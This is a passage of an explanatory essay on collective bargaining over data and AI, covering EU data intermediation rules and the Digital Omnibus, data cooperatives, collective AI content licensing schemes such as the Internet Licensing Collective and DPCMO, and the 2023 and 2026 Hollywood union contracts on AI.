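A service doesn't need a licence, but it must notify a national authority before it starts. The authority can fine it or order it to stop if it breaks the rules, most of which are in Article 12. The Commission keeps a public register of the services that have notified an authority. An intermediary may not use the data for its own purposes and may make them available only to the people or companies it connects members with. It must also run the service through a separate legal entity, and its prices may not depend on whether a customer buys its other products. So a company that holds 500,000 people's browsing histories as an intermediary could not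 use them to train its own AI model or to target advertisements for its parent company.

Article 12 also requires services for individuals to act in those individuals' best interest when helping them exercise their rights, which the Act's preamble calls a fiduciary duty. This includes informing them clearly about the intended uses of their data and the usual terms before they consent, and advising them where appropriate. Balkin wanted to place such a duty on companies that profit from users' data, whereas the EU placed it on intermediaries and removed most of their opportunities to profit from the data. Those restrictions make disloyalty easier to detect, because a regulator can more easily check whether an intermediary used data for a forbidden purpose than whether it gave good advice. The duty doesn't specify how hard an intermediary should bargain.

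The ban on other uses also creates a problem for cooperatives. Hardjono and Pentland's cooperative would help its members mainly by analysing their data rather than passing it on, so in the EU it would probably need a second legal entity for that work. A large company can afford another subsidiary, but a cooperative with a few hundred members might not be able to.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to loosen these rules as part of the Digital Omnibus, a bill to simplify EU digital law. The bill would move the rules into the Data Act and make registration voluntary. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that only registered services could call themselves a provider "recognised in the Union" and use the official logo. Services would no longer need a separate legal entity for intermediation, but would have to keep it functionally separate from their other business, with some safeguards.

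The member states' governments in the Council of the EU broadly accepted the case for change. A June 2026 draft of their position, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), describes the existing rules as too strict for services to finance themselves sustainably. It still calls these services an "emerging market" four years after the Act passed. The draft would also let public bodies fund legally separate intermediaries. That could help cooperatives that cannot attract investors, although a city that both funds a drivers' cooperative and buys its data would have considerable influence over it.

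The bill is not yet law, so the 2022 rules still apply. The governments settled their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but talks between the Council and the Parliament cannot begin until the Parliament has a position too (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Two of the Parliament's committees had produced a joint draft in June with new rules on data intermediation (MLex, *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report*, 2026). By early December, however, a split within the EPP, the largest party group, had halted the Parliament's negotiations, as the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reports in *Digital Omnibus*.

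Digital rights groups oppose the change. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus reopens the EU data acquis* argues that compulsory registration was meant to give people a label backed by enforceable duties, and that the system now risks existing in name only. The concern is reasonable, because a company that chose not to register would presumably owe its users little beyond what ordinary privacy and contract law requires, and people who don't read terms of service are unlikely to check for a registration logo.

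The governments also have a point, since a strict duty helps no one if no service can afford to comply with it. Fiduciary duty kept some firms out of even the much richer market for annuities. A better compromise might be to drop the requirement for a separate legal entity, which is expensive for small cooperatives, but keep the best-interest duty compulsory for every service that deals with individuals.

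### Why few people join

Looser rules would probably not make cooperatives popular. The Act imposes the same duties on investor-owned services, so it can't explain most of the difference in size between them and cooperatives.

One reason is that each member's share is small. The driver in the earlier example earned $15, or $7.50 an hour if she spent two hours installing the app, reading about the city's offer and voting. Some of the benefits also go to people who don't join, since any driver can use the new loading bays. A cooperative needs more of its members' time than a company does, because its elections and assemblies only check the leaders if members take part.

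Money is only part of the explanation. MIDATA's account holders contribute data to research without pay, and Mozilla's Common Voice project, which collects speech recordings, has attracted more than half a million volunteers. People seem willing to give data to a cause they believe in, and a cooperative that offers $15 but no such cause is less attractive.

Cooperatives also depend on other companies for their data. A driver can record her own trips and earnings, but the platform knows what each passenger paid and which other drivers it offered the job to. If her cooperative relies on software that copies data from the platform's app, the platform can redesign the app and cut off the supply. European privacy law gives people a right to a copy of data they have provided, but this right doesn't cover everything a company has worked out about them. The platform may therefore control the data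 the cooperative has to sell, even though the cooperative is meant to offset the platform's power.

Finally, data about one person often reveal something about others. Suppose the city wants to know how long drivers wait between jobs, and waiting times typically differ from the average by about six minutes. A random sample of 300 drivers would usually estimate the average to within about 40 seconds, and a sample of 3,000 to within about 13 seconds. Once a few hundred drivers have sold their data, the city has little reason to pay the rest, and refusing to sell protects very little. A cooperative can solve this problem only if it represents so many drivers that the city can't find a few hundred elsewhere.

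The same overlap affects people who are not members. A driver's trip records show where her passengers live, and a patient's genetic data reveal something about his sister. Like the friends of the Facebook quiz-takers, these people never consented. The cooperative's fiduciary duty is to its members, so outsiders have to rely on privacy law.

### Mozilla Data Collective and AI developers

There seems to be no public example yet of a data cooperative negotiating terms with a large AI developer. Mozilla Data Collective, a marketplace for AI training data that launched in November 2025, is similar to a data cooperative. Gillin (2026), in *Mozilla Data Collective seeks to build AI's data economy around trust*, traces it partly to the experience of Common Voice. As generative AI spread, communities that had happily recorded their languages began to ask who profited from the free data. Some still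 wanted the data open to everyone, while others wanted more control or payment.

Contributors to the marketplace can share a dataset openly, require attribution, limit it to education or research, restrict it to certain regions or ask for money. E.M. Lewis-Jong, the marketplace's founder and chief executive, describes the aim as "fair value exchange". Contributors set the licence for their datasets but, unlike members of a cooperative, don't elect the people who run the organisation. However, they have much less work to do, because they don't have to build an organisation or find buyers themselves.

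It also has to deal with disagreement. Suppose 5,000 people have recorded speech in a minority language, and 3,000 of them want the recordings to be free so that developers will support the language, while 2,000 want to be paid. If each speaker chooses a licence, the dataset splits in two, and a developer may use only the free part. If the community decides together, someone has to decide who belongs to it and whether a majority can give away other people's recordings. Hardjono and Pentland's rule of individual consent would protect the 2,000, but they would probably earn nothing.

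Restrictions on use are harder to enforce with AI than with a city's traffic statistics. A contributor who allows only educational use cannot easily find out whether a company trained a commercial model on her voice. A developer that can get similar recordings elsewhere, or take them from the open web without asking, has little reason to accept restrictive terms.

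## Bargaining as a group over data used to train AI

A few people who hold out for payment for their voice recordings gain little when a developer can use their neighbours' recordings instead, but a whole community might gain something by refusing together. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes that everyone who produces information for AI bargain this way, including journalists, scientists and people who chat with language models. Trusted representatives would negotiate payment, what developers may build with the data and what developers must report about its use.

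### Why competition pushes the price towards zero

In a competitive market, sellers undercut one another until the price is close to the cost of supplying one more unit. An article costs almost nothing to copy, so its price can fall to almost nothing. Suppose 50 websites each spend $200 on a report of the same football match, and an AI developer needs only one report. Each website would rather sell its report for $1 than lose the sale, so the price falls to about $1 and no website recovers its $200.

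Sellers can keep prices higher only if something limits supply. Vincent and colleagues describe how copyright, patents, secrecy and monopoly have limited the supply of information in the past, while governments paid for research that markets would not fund. Copyright covers a report's wording but not its facts, and they expect AI to weaken it by making those facts much easier to extract. They conclude that sellers have to coordinate, and fear that otherwise there will be a "capital singularity", in which a few very rich owners collect most of the value of everyone's information. That prediction is speculative, but the case for joint bargaining doesn't depend on it.

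The proposal draws on an earlier idea called "data as labor". In 2018 the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, the economist Glen Weyl and three colleagues argued that what people write and click is work that makes AI valuable, though companies treat it as a free by-product of using a service. Lanier and Weyl also proposed "mediators of individual data", organisations that would negotiate pay for contributors much as a union does for employees.

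### What a joint refusal is worth

Suppose 10,000 people contribute voice recordings to a developer to train a model. If one person leaves, the developer loses $10, because the other 9,999 people's recordings contain nearly everything the model could learn from that person's. If 5,000 leave together, whole dialects disappear from the data and the developer loses $400,000.

The developer will pay no more than $10 to keep any one person's data, so separate deals with all 5,000 people are worth at most $50,000. A joint deal is worth up to $400,000, or $80 per person. The group would probably get less than that, since its members also earn nothing if the talks fail.

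If the developer can buy substitute data for $60,000, it won't pay the group more than $60,000, or $12 per member. If running the group costs $3 per member, each member would keep $9 and might have done better alone.

Even if the developer has no substitute, the group's members have to keep refusing together. The first departure costs the developer only $10, but 5,000 departures cost an average of $80 each. If the loss rises evenly, the last departure costs about $150. The developer could offer a wavering member $100 to stay with the developer, which is more than an $80 share of the joint deal. If enough members accept, the joint refusal fails. Unions face the same problem when some employees work through a strike.

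### How replaceable human data is

Prices would be the best evidence of what developers would pay to keep a source of data, but confidentiality agreements keep many of them secret. Madhav Chinnappa, a former Google employee, told the Reuters Institute in 2026 that OpenAI appears to sign one deal per country, usually with the largest publisher. This suggests that a second national newspaper adds much less value for OpenAI than the first.

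Developers also seem less interested in paying for training data. The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) reports that Rob Kelly, who has logged 99 licensing deals, finds training becoming a less common part of them. A likely reason is that a developer needs an old article only once and may already have a copy, whereas an AI search engine needs new articles as they are published. Developers can also train on text generated by other companies' models.

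Tom West, who runs the British non-profit Publishers' Licensing Services, takes the opposite view in *New AI licensing scheme to help smaller publishers strike deals with platforms* (Tobitt, 2026). He argues that reliable content is getting scarcer as publishers block scrapers, and that AI companies know they need human work. A report by Mather Economics estimated that collective licensing could bring publishers 15% to 35% of AI companies' revenue. But West sells licences, and Mather's figure comes from an economic model rather than actual prices. Human writing as a whole is probably very hard to replace, but most single collections are not, so publishers of fresh news or specialised material should have a stronger bargaining position than owners of old text.

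A developer doesn't need a substitute if it can legally copy the original without paying. *AI, Copyright, and the Commons* (Hollich, 2026) shows that courts disagree about whether it can. American judges found training to be fair use in *Bartz v. Anthropic* but not in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, and a German court held that OpenAI infringed copyright by storing song lyrics in its model. Anthropic's later $1.5 billion settlement with authors concerned pirated copies and did not resolve the wider question. Where copying is legal, a group can charge at most roughly what it would cost a developer to get around the publishers' technical barriers.

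### The antitrust obstacle

Competition law generally forbids independent sellers from agreeing on a price. American law exempts employees' unions, so 50 photographers employed by a newspaper can form a union and bargain over pay. But 50 freelance photographers who agree to charge an AI developer at least $20 a picture may be breaking the law, even if they earn less than the employees. Publishers are businesses too, and the law firm Crowell & Moring's *How Really Simple Licensing May Change Online Content Licensing* (2025) identifies an antitrust risk in one of their joint licensing schemes.

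Vincent and colleagues think that fear of prosecution may stop people from organising. They ask the FTC, the Department of Justice and their foreign counterparts for a "safe harbor", meaning guidance or rules confirming that joint ventures to strengthen information producers' bargaining power are legal. They add that American states may be able to protect some of these ventures.

The main objection is that competition law exists to protect buyers from such agreements. If the 5,000 contributors raise their total pay from $50,000 to $400,000 and the developer passes the increase on to 100,000 subscribers, each subscriber pays $3.50 more. Vincent and colleagues concede in a footnote that collective action could create an unhealthy "labor cartel". They also expect users to benefit from better information and models, but that would happen only if the extra money led people to produce more or better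 work. A safe harbour would be easier to defend if it covered only groups whose members remained free to sell separately.

Music licensing offers a precedent. In 1979 the US Supreme Court refused to treat blanket licences, which cover a music society's whole catalogue for one fee, as automatically illegal price-fixing. One reason was that composers could still license their songs themselves. But this freedom also lets a buyer make separate deals with individual members, so the feature that helps protect a group from price-fixing claims may also weaken its bargaining position.

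Some publishers avoid the problem by leaving price out of their cooperation. The BBC, the Financial Times, the Guardian and others founded a coalition called SPUR in February 2026 to develop common standards for AI licences, but its members negotiate their own deals. SPUR gained more than 40 members in October, including the New York Times, according to *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR* (Tobitt, 2026).

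### The Internet Licensing Collective

The RSL Collective, which became the Internet Licensing Collective in November 2026, is a non-profit that negotiates a joint price with AI companies for a blanket licence to all its members' content. It began in September 2025 alongside Really Simple Licensing, a standard for a file that lists a website's terms for visiting software. It had over 50 partners in November 2025, according to Digiday's *Arena Group, BuzzFeed, USA Today Co, Vox Media join RSL’s AI content*. *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that by the relaunch a year later, the group counted more than 3,000 media brands, content owners and publishing platforms. The Guardian, the Associated Press, Reddit and Wikipedia had joined by then.

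The collective's first customer is Yahoo, which will pay to use members' content in the answers of its AI search engine, Scout. This is weak evidence of bargaining power. Yahoo is both a member and the counterparty, as it was among the collective's first partners in 2025. It also has a much smaller role in AI than OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, none of which had announced a licence by mid-November 2026. Finally, the deal does not cover training.

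RSL Collective's *Collective License* includes terms for training. A developer pays a royalty, or links to the source, whenever its product uses a member's content to generate a result. A search engine can log which pages it retrieved for an answer, but a trained model draws on millions of documents, and nobody can easily tell how much a particular article contributed. Vincent and colleagues want researchers to improve methods for estimating this, partly so that a group can judge whether an offer is good.

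Yahoo's fee depends on revenue, but Doug Leeds, the collective's co-founder, would not tell Guaglione the amount (Guaglione, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*). The collective divides the money according to how much of a publisher's content an AI product uses and whether it credits the publisher. For example, an article that the product uses only to check a fact earns less than election results that it displays with a credit to the Associated Press (quoted in Deck, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model*).

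Dividing the fees by use favours large publishers. Suppose a search product earns $10 million and pays 20% of that to the collective, which keeps a tenth for costs. An equal split of the remaining $1.8 million would give each of 3,000 members $600. If the split is by use and 100 large publishers supply 80% of the content used, they receive $14,400 each and the other 2,900 receive about $124 each. The rule is still defensible, because equal shares would reward people for setting up websites that nobody reads. Small publishers may also have no better option. In *RSL's AI-use compensation plan for news* (Veseling, 2026), John Boyden, the collective's head of partnerships, said that most publishers earned "effectively zero" from AI.

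Members can exclude particular content or licences, make their own deals, and join one month and leave the next. RSL Collective's *The RSL 1.0 Standard* describes permissions that distinguish training from search and summaries, commercial users from schools, and one country from another. A majority that wants cash therefore can't sell the work of a minority that objects to training, which was the danger in the vote between Offer A and Offer B. But this freedom weakens the collective's leverage, because it can't promise a developer every member's work or threaten to withhold all of it.

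A refusal also has to work in practice. Publishers using robots.txt, the older file for controlling visiting software, often can't block AI summaries in search results without risking their place in ordinary search. The new standard lets them block the summaries and stay in ordinary search, but only if AI companies honour it. Cloudflare, Akamai and Fastly, which deliver and protect much of the web's traffic, have agreed to use the standard to check crawlers, the programs that collect web pages.

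Membership is free, and the collective will fund itself from a percentage of the licence fees. Like an estate agent on commission, it may therefore settle for a low offer. Boyden said it was "chomping at the bit" to get paid. Collective management organisations like this one often have codes of conduct that require them to act in members' interests without discrimination, according to News/Media Alliance's *AI Licensing 101 Handout* (2025). Leeds promises clear rules for dividing the money, but outsiders can't judge how well he bargained while the fee stays secret.

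### The British and Danish collectives

The British licence is closer to the original proposal because it covers training. The Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA), which has long collected fees for copying published text, developed it with Publishers' Licensing Services and a society that represents authors. CLA's *AI training licensing for businesses* calls it the world's first voluntary collective licence for generative AI training. The licence also covers fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a task, and retrieval, in which a model looks up sources before it answers.

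The licence is meant for people whom developers otherwise ignore. Serena Dederding of the CLA told a UK Parliament committee that direct deals mostly connect larger developers with larger publishers. Publishers have to opt in and can choose which content to include. The CLA planned to launch the licence in the third quarter of 2025, but publishers began opting in only in March 2026, when the agency had just begun talks with AI companies. No developer appears to have signed publicly since then.

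An American counterpart, the Copyright Clearance Center, has an easier market because its customers already pay for content. It extended the licences it sells to companies to cover their private language models. Digiday reports that the centre surveys samples of what those companies use and pays publishers every six months.

Denmark provides the best test of solidarity. DPCMO has represented almost the entire Danish news industry, including the public broadcaster, since 2021. The Reuters Institute reports that no Danish news organisation has made a separate deal with OpenAI, so the group has avoided the defections that would ruin the 5,000 contributors' refusal. DPCMO has interim agreements with search engines, including Google and Bing, over the snippets they display, although it still disagrees with Google about the price. It has no agreement with most of the big generative AI companies.

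Karen Rønde, DPCMO's chief executive, says that OpenAI and Google do not dispute having trained on Danish content but will not pay for it. The companies already have the existing articles, so a joint refusal can only deny them new ones, and a market as small as Denmark may not matter much to them. The largest Danish publishers may lose out by bargaining as a group, because OpenAI tends to sign with the biggest publisher in a country and one of them might have got a deal alone. In February 2026 DPCMO announced that it was suing OpenAI. If it wins, small papers that could never have afforded to sue will gain the most.

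### Who gets paid

These collectives mainly represent companies that own or host content, which other people may have written. Reddit can join the Internet Licensing Collective, but someone who has spent ten years answering plumbing questions on Reddit has no vote there and no claim on its royalties. Rijo (2026), in *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues*, reports a similar argument about journalists and musicians, that licence fees go to rightsholders, who may be publishers or record labels instead of the creators. Vincent and colleagues want to include ordinary users, but the collectives with the most members so far have grown out of publishing.

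Contracts or legislation could direct some of the money to authors. *Copyright and AI in the UK* proposes giving authors, artists and performers a legal right to a share of the licensing revenue that intermediaries negotiate. This would help a novelist more than the plumber, who may have written only a few lines in each answer and would need an organisation to count them.

Authors can also license their books through a platform called Created by Humans. They choose which rights to offer, and for each proposed deal they receive a notice that names the buyer, the restrictions and the approximate fee. According to the Authors Guild's *Created by Humans AI Licensing FAQ*, the deal includes their work unless they decline within seven days. An author on a two-week holiday could therefore miss the chance to refuse a developer she dislikes, although she did choose to offer those rights.

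### Closing the open web

Some critics think restricting access to data could do more harm than unpaid AI training. If publishers block every visitor who hasn't paid, students, archivists and small developers lose access along with OpenAI. West cites a "trend towards almost a closed web" as a reason for AI companies to buy his licence, but defenders of open access fear that trend. *Copyright and AI in the UK* argues that even an opt-out system for training raises costs and makes it harder for new firms to enter the market. Hollich warns that restrictive licences can get in the way of human readers while doing little to stop AI companies.

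Vincent and colleagues reply that open data does not benefit everyone equally. Anyone may read a public database, but a company with $10 billion to spend on computers can do far more with it than a student. They suggest representatives could keep some data open to all except the market leaders.

The effect on small developers depends heavily on how the fee is calculated. A flat fee of $5 million is trivial for a company with $10 billion in revenue but impossible for a start-up with $2 million. At 1% of revenue, the large company would pay $100 million and the start-up $20,000. Leeds defends the Internet Licensing Collective's revenue-based fee because it lets newcomers in, and he seems to be right. Private deals don't assure small firms of access, and Davies and Guaglione (2026) report in *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* that Google has been expanding its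 own payment scheme for publishers.

However, a fair fee doesn't remove the head start of developers that copied the web before publishers began to block them. A newcomer would have to pay for old articles that its larger rivals copied for free, unless courts or collectives make those rivals pay for past copying too.

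## The Hollywood unions' contracts on AI, 2023 and 2026

Film and television writers also produce text that AI developers want, but they bargain through a union. The Writers Guild of America (WGA) and SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, negotiate every few years with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which represents the studios. These negotiations resemble bargaining with AI companies, but the counterparty is a group of employers that may use AI themselves or license scripts to AI developers. A studio usually owns the scripts it pays for, so the writer cannot license them and can only bargain for a share of what the studio receives.

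### Where a union's power comes from

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 obliges an American employer to bargain in good faith with its employees' union over pay, hours and working conditions. AI developers have no such duty to publishers' collectives, so OpenAI can decline to negotiate with them, whereas a studio that refused to meet the writers would break the law. But the duty does not require agreement, and a studio can discuss a proposal on AI and still reject it.

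The union is also the exclusive representative of everyone who does the work it covers, including people who don't want a union. A studio therefore cannot undercut the contract through separate deals with wavering writers, the way the developer could with the 5,000 voice contributors. Famous writers still negotiate more for themselves, because the contract mostly sets minimums. Unions also mostly avoid the antitrust risk that freelancers and publishers face.

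When employers concede, the threat of a strike is often the reason. Suppose a strike costs the studios $5 million a day, and the writers want a rule on AI that would cost the studios $200 million over the life of the contract. The studios do better to accept the rule if they expect the strike to last more than 40 days. The writers lose their pay during a strike, so the outcome depends a lot on which side can hold out longer.

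AI could weaken this threat. If software could write usable scripts during a strike, the studios' losses might fall to $1 million a day, and they could hold out for 200 days before it would be cheaper to accept the rule. A limit on AI therefore protects the union's future bargaining power as well as its members' jobs.

### What the writers won in 2023

The WGA went on strike for 148 days, starting in May 2023. It had asked the studios not to use AI to write or rewrite scripts and not to let anyone train AI on members' work. The studios had offered annual meetings to discuss technology.

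According to Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, the contract that ended the strike barred studios from using AI-generated text to reduce a writer's credit or pay, and from requiring writers to use AI. A studio also has to tell a writer when material it gives her came from AI.

The 2023 rule on pay prevents studios from using AI drafts to pay writers less. Suppose an original script pays $100,000 and a rewrite pays $35,000. Without the rule, a studio could generate a poor first draft with AI, hire a writer to fix it and save $65,000. Under the 2023 terms, the AI draft does not count as an earlier script, so the writer earns the full fee. Studios can still buy fewer scripts.

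The strike achieved much less on AI training. The contract did not settle whether studios could let developers train on members' scripts, but the guild kept its right to argue that they could not. The contract also gave the guild a right to meet each studio at least twice a year to discuss the studio's use of AI.

### Notice without payment in 2026

The next contract runs from May 2026 to May 2030. Under the WGA's (2026) memorandum of agreement, a studio that licenses scripts to train a commercial AI system must notify the guild in writing. If the guild asks, the studio must also meet to discuss the licence, "including remuneration, if any". Writers sought payment for such use but did not get it.

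The clause applies only if the developer is an unaffiliated company, pays the studio for the licence, and is training a public system that creates new outputs. A studio does not have to notify the guild under this clause if it trains a model for its own staff or licenses scripts to a sister company. The gap for sister companies could matter at Amazon, which owns a film studio and also develops AI models.

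The clause may also leave out finished films. According to the WGA's summary for members, it covers scripts and the productions based on them, but the memorandum, which prevails where the two differ, mentions only "literary material". A studio that licensed its films without the scripts might argue that it owed the writers no notice.

Suppose a studio licenses 1,000 scripts for $20 million. If writers had a right to 10%, they would receive $2,000 per script, but the contract gives them a right to a meeting instead. Book authors, by contrast, won money from Anthropic by suing. The meeting has some value because the guild may learn about a deal it would otherwise have missed and can use the price to prepare for its next negotiation. But the studio can ask for a confidentiality agreement first, so members may never see the price.

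The guild will also have little leverage at such a meeting, since unions usually promise not to strike while a contract is in force. Its best remaining argument may be that the National Labor Relations Act requires a studio to bargain over the licence. The clause leaves that argument open because it preserves whatever rights the guild has under the Act.

### The actors' test for synthetic performers

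Actors face a more direct substitute in the synthetic performer, an AI-generated character that looks like a human actor but is not recognisable as any particular one. The best known is Tilly Norwood, which caused an uproar in Hollywood in 2025. A digital replica reproduces a real performer's voice or likeness, as SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024) explains. SAG-AFTRA won rules on consent and pay for replicas in 2023.

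Before the 2026 talks, people in the industry expected the union to propose a "Tilly Tax". Under it, a producer who used a synthetic performer would have paid into a fund what a human actor would have earned. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* reports that the studios refused to consider the tax because their use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical.

The studios instead accepted a test. According to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), the studios "do not intend" to use a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. The producer must show that the synthetic performer adds value over a digital replica as well as over a human actor, which makes the test harder to pass. A producer might say that a fall from a burning building is too dangerous for an actor,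 but a replica of the actor could take the same fall, and the actor would be paid for it.

The contract does not define "significant additional value". A producer could argue that a cheap synthetic performer adds such value by leaving more money for the rest of the film. Accepting that argument would probably defeat the purpose of the test, but an arbitrator might have to decide.

Before using a synthetic performer, a producer has to notify the union and bargain with it on a fixed schedule. If they do not agree, the union can go to arbitration and seek damages. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, told TheWrap that he expected the process to take about a month. The delay alone could deter a producer who has already booked a studio and a crew.

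The damages may exceed what a human actor would have earned. Suppose the actor would have cost $20,000, the software costs almost nothing, and the producer sees a 50% chance of losing in arbitration. If damages were limited to $20,000, breaking the rule would cost $10,000 on average, half as much as hiring the actor. Hiring the actor would be cheaper only if the award exceeded $40,000. The contract allows an award that large but does not guarantee it.

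SAG-AFTRA also strengthened the rules on replicas. From July 2027, producers of new films will need an actor's consent to use a replica to dub the actor's performance into another language. During a strike, producers may not use a replica if the use requires consent and the actor could refuse to work. This limits their ability to hold out against a strike by using replicas of striking actors.

The actors got almost the same clause on AI training as the writers, which provides for notice of a licence and a discussion, including of pay, "if any". The similar wording suggests that the studios had set a limit on what they would concede and kept to it with both unions.

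### What the ratification votes show

Both memberships approved their contracts by large majorities. The writers voted 4,282 to 456 in favour (90.38%), the WGA (2026) announced in April. In June, 91.42% of voting actors approved theirs, on a turnout of 19.25%, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*.

SAG-AFTRA has about 160,000 members, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA and AMPTP Reach Tentative Agreement* (2026), so roughly 30,800 voted, and roughly 28,200, or fewer than 18% of all members, voted for the contract.

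This does not mean that most members opposed it. For a majority of the whole membership to have been against the contract, about 60% of non-voters would have had to oppose it, while fewer than 9% of voters did. Many members may not have voted because they saw no serious campaign against the deal or rarely work under this contract. In 2023, after the actors' 118-day strike, turnout was about 38% and about 22% of voters voted no, so members seem to vote more when a contract is more disputed.

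Low turnout weakens the vote as a check on the union's leaders. SAG-AFTRA's constitution requires a members' referendum on this contract, as Stand-In Central explains. But at that turnout, the leaders needed only about 15,400 votes to win, less than a tenth of the membership. The leaders would have had more reason to worry about an unpopular clause if they had expected most members to read the contract and vote.

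Members also have to accept or reject the whole package. An actor who liked the 3% annual raises but found the test for synthetic performers too vague could not vote for the raises alone. A rejection would have meant more negotiation and perhaps a strike. The same applies to the writers, so their 90% approval is poor evidence of what they thought about getting notice without payment.

### Who gained and lost from the writers' health deal

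Many writers probably cared more about health insurance than about AI. The studios finance the writers' health fund by contributing a percentage of what they pay each writer, up to a cap. The fund was under strain because writers had fewer jobs and its in-network costs had risen by 13% a year since 2019. The 2026 contract raised the caps and increased the contribution rate from 13% to 16.25%, then to 16.75% in 2027.

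The WGA expects these changes to bring the fund at least $321 million over four years. About $280 million of that is new money from the studios. The rest comes from contributions for paid parental leave, which had greatly exceeded costs.

In exchange, the guild agreed to make coverage harder to get. A writer had to earn $46,759 a year to qualify before the deal, and will have to earn $53,773 from July 2027. About $2,100 of the increase would have happened anyway, because the threshold rises with the contract's minimum fees. The other $4,900 comes from a new rule that sets the threshold 10% higher. Because of that rule, a writer who earns $50,000 a year will lose her insurance.

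Some better-paid writers lose too. Writers can collect points in good years and use them to stay insured between jobs. A writer who earned $130,000 a year used to collect two points annually, and after five years had enough for an extra year of coverage. From 2027 she will collect none, because the first point will require earnings of $200,000. Premiums will also rise, and the main plan's annual out-of-pocket limit for in-network care will go from $1,000 to $2,500 per person.

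The guild has a reasonable defence. Insurance cost an average of about $24,700 per writer, and under the old rates a writer had to earn nearly $190,000 for her contributions to cover that. A writer earning $50,000 generated only $6,500, so better-paid colleagues' contributions paid for most of her insurance. If the fund ran out of money, everyone's coverage would be at risk.

But the guild could have divided the cost differently. Suppose the higher threshold excludes 300 writers, each of whom would cost the fund $16,000 a year more than the studios contribute for her. Keeping them would cost $4.8 million a year, or $80 a month for each of 5,000 other members. Some would probably pay that, since they could fall below the threshold themselves in a bad year, but the 5,000 could easily outvote the 300.

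Nothing in the public record shows that the guild gave up payment for AI training to get the health money. The WGA memorandum lists AI and health as separate items, without linking them. The health money is tied to the cuts, because the studios' higher contributions depend on the fund's trustees adopting changes to the plan.

The guild more likely accepted smaller raises in exchange for the health money. Most of the writers' minimums rose by 1.5% in the first year, while the actors' rose by 3%. A trade involving AI is still possible, since negotiators often drop one demand to make progress on another without writing it down.

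### The duty of fair representation

A writer who loses her insurance under the deal would have little chance of winning a lawsuit against the guild. American unions owe everyone they represent a duty of fair representation, but the Supreme Court's interpretation of that duty leaves them a lot of freedom.

The duty of fair representation originated in *Steele v. Louisville & Nashville Railroad* (1944). A union of locomotive firemen did not admit Black workers but was legally their exclusive representative. It negotiated an agreement that restricted Black firemen's jobs, and Bester Steele lost a good post to white men with less seniority. The Court held that a union with this power must represent all the workers fairly, in good faith and without hostile discrimination. It added that a contract could still treat workers differently for relevant reasons, such as seniority.

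*Vaca v. Sipes* (1967) concerned the complaint of one worker, Benjamin Owens, whom a meatpacking company had dismissed because of his high blood pressure. His union pursued the case until a doctor it had paid for gave an unfavourable report, then refused to go to arbitration. The Court sided with the union, holding that a union breaches its duty only when its conduct is arbitrary, discriminatory or in bad faith. A worker has no absolute right to arbitration, even if his complaint has merit.

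In *Air Line Pilots Association v. O'Neill* (1991) the Court applied the same standard to negotiations. The union had ended a long strike at Continental Airlines on terms that some pilots considered worse than going back to work without a deal. The Court held that a bargain is arbitrary only if it is so far outside a "wide range of reasonableness" that it is irrational, so even a settlement that turned out badly could be lawful under this standard.

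The Court compared the duty to a trustee's, but it is much easier to satisfy. A union that acts honestly and without discrimination only has to avoid being irrational. This leniency makes sense because almost any contract disappoints some members, and a union that expected each of them to sue could hardly sign one. A separate 1959 law holds union officers to stricter fiduciary duties when they handle the union's money.

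Raising the health threshold to keep the fund solvent would almost certainly be legal under this standard. A secret exemption for the negotiators' friends would probably be illegal, as would a deal the negotiators accepted because a studio had bribed them. The duty therefore protects members from favouritism and corruption, but very little from a bad bargain. Members can only vote down a bad bargain or vote against those responsible at the next election.

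### How common AI clauses are elsewhere

The most widely quoted figures on AI clauses are European. *Collective bargaining on artificial intelligence at work* (2025), an article by Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working life, reports that 20% of service-sector unions had an agreement that addressed AI and 42% were in talks about it.

Eurofound's figures come from *Collective Bargaining Practices on AI and Algorithmic Management in European Services Sectors*, for which Brunnerová, Ceccon and colleagues surveyed 148 union representatives in 32 countries. They worked with UNI Europa, a federation of service unions, and the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation. The 20% is based on only 90 responses, so it represents about 18 unions. Another 69% had no such agreement, and 11% did not know. The 42% includes discussions that were not strictly collective bargaining.

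The survey closed on 19 September 2023, days before the Hollywood writers reached their deal, so its results are old. They may also have been too high at the time, because unions interested in AI were presumably more likely to respond. Eurofound cites official Spanish statistics showing that only 110 of 1,773 agreements (about 6%) regulated any new technologies in 2023.

AI clauses have become more common since then. In WageIndicator's *Shaping the Future of Work* (2026), Birte Dedden of UNI Europa says that a second round of research in 2025 found them across Europe, especially in Spain and Italy. A national framework in Spain requires new agreements to cover AI or digitalisation. The Italian agreements are unusually specific, with rules for particular tools such as chatbots in call centres.

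Most of the earlier clauses were modest. Kahancová (2024), in *Collective Bargaining Practices on Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Management*, reports on about 30 agreements. Of these, 22 covered training and 18 covered the union's involvement when employers introduce new technology. Only three covered surveillance, and one covered using AI to recruit workers, organise work or assess staff.

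In Denmark, the union 3F got more in its 2024 agreement with the cleaning platform Hilfr. The company must explain and justify decisions its algorithms make, and workers can challenge them through the country's labour dispute system. Hilfr must also link to an online "clubhouse" where cleaners can elect representatives and talk without their employer watching.

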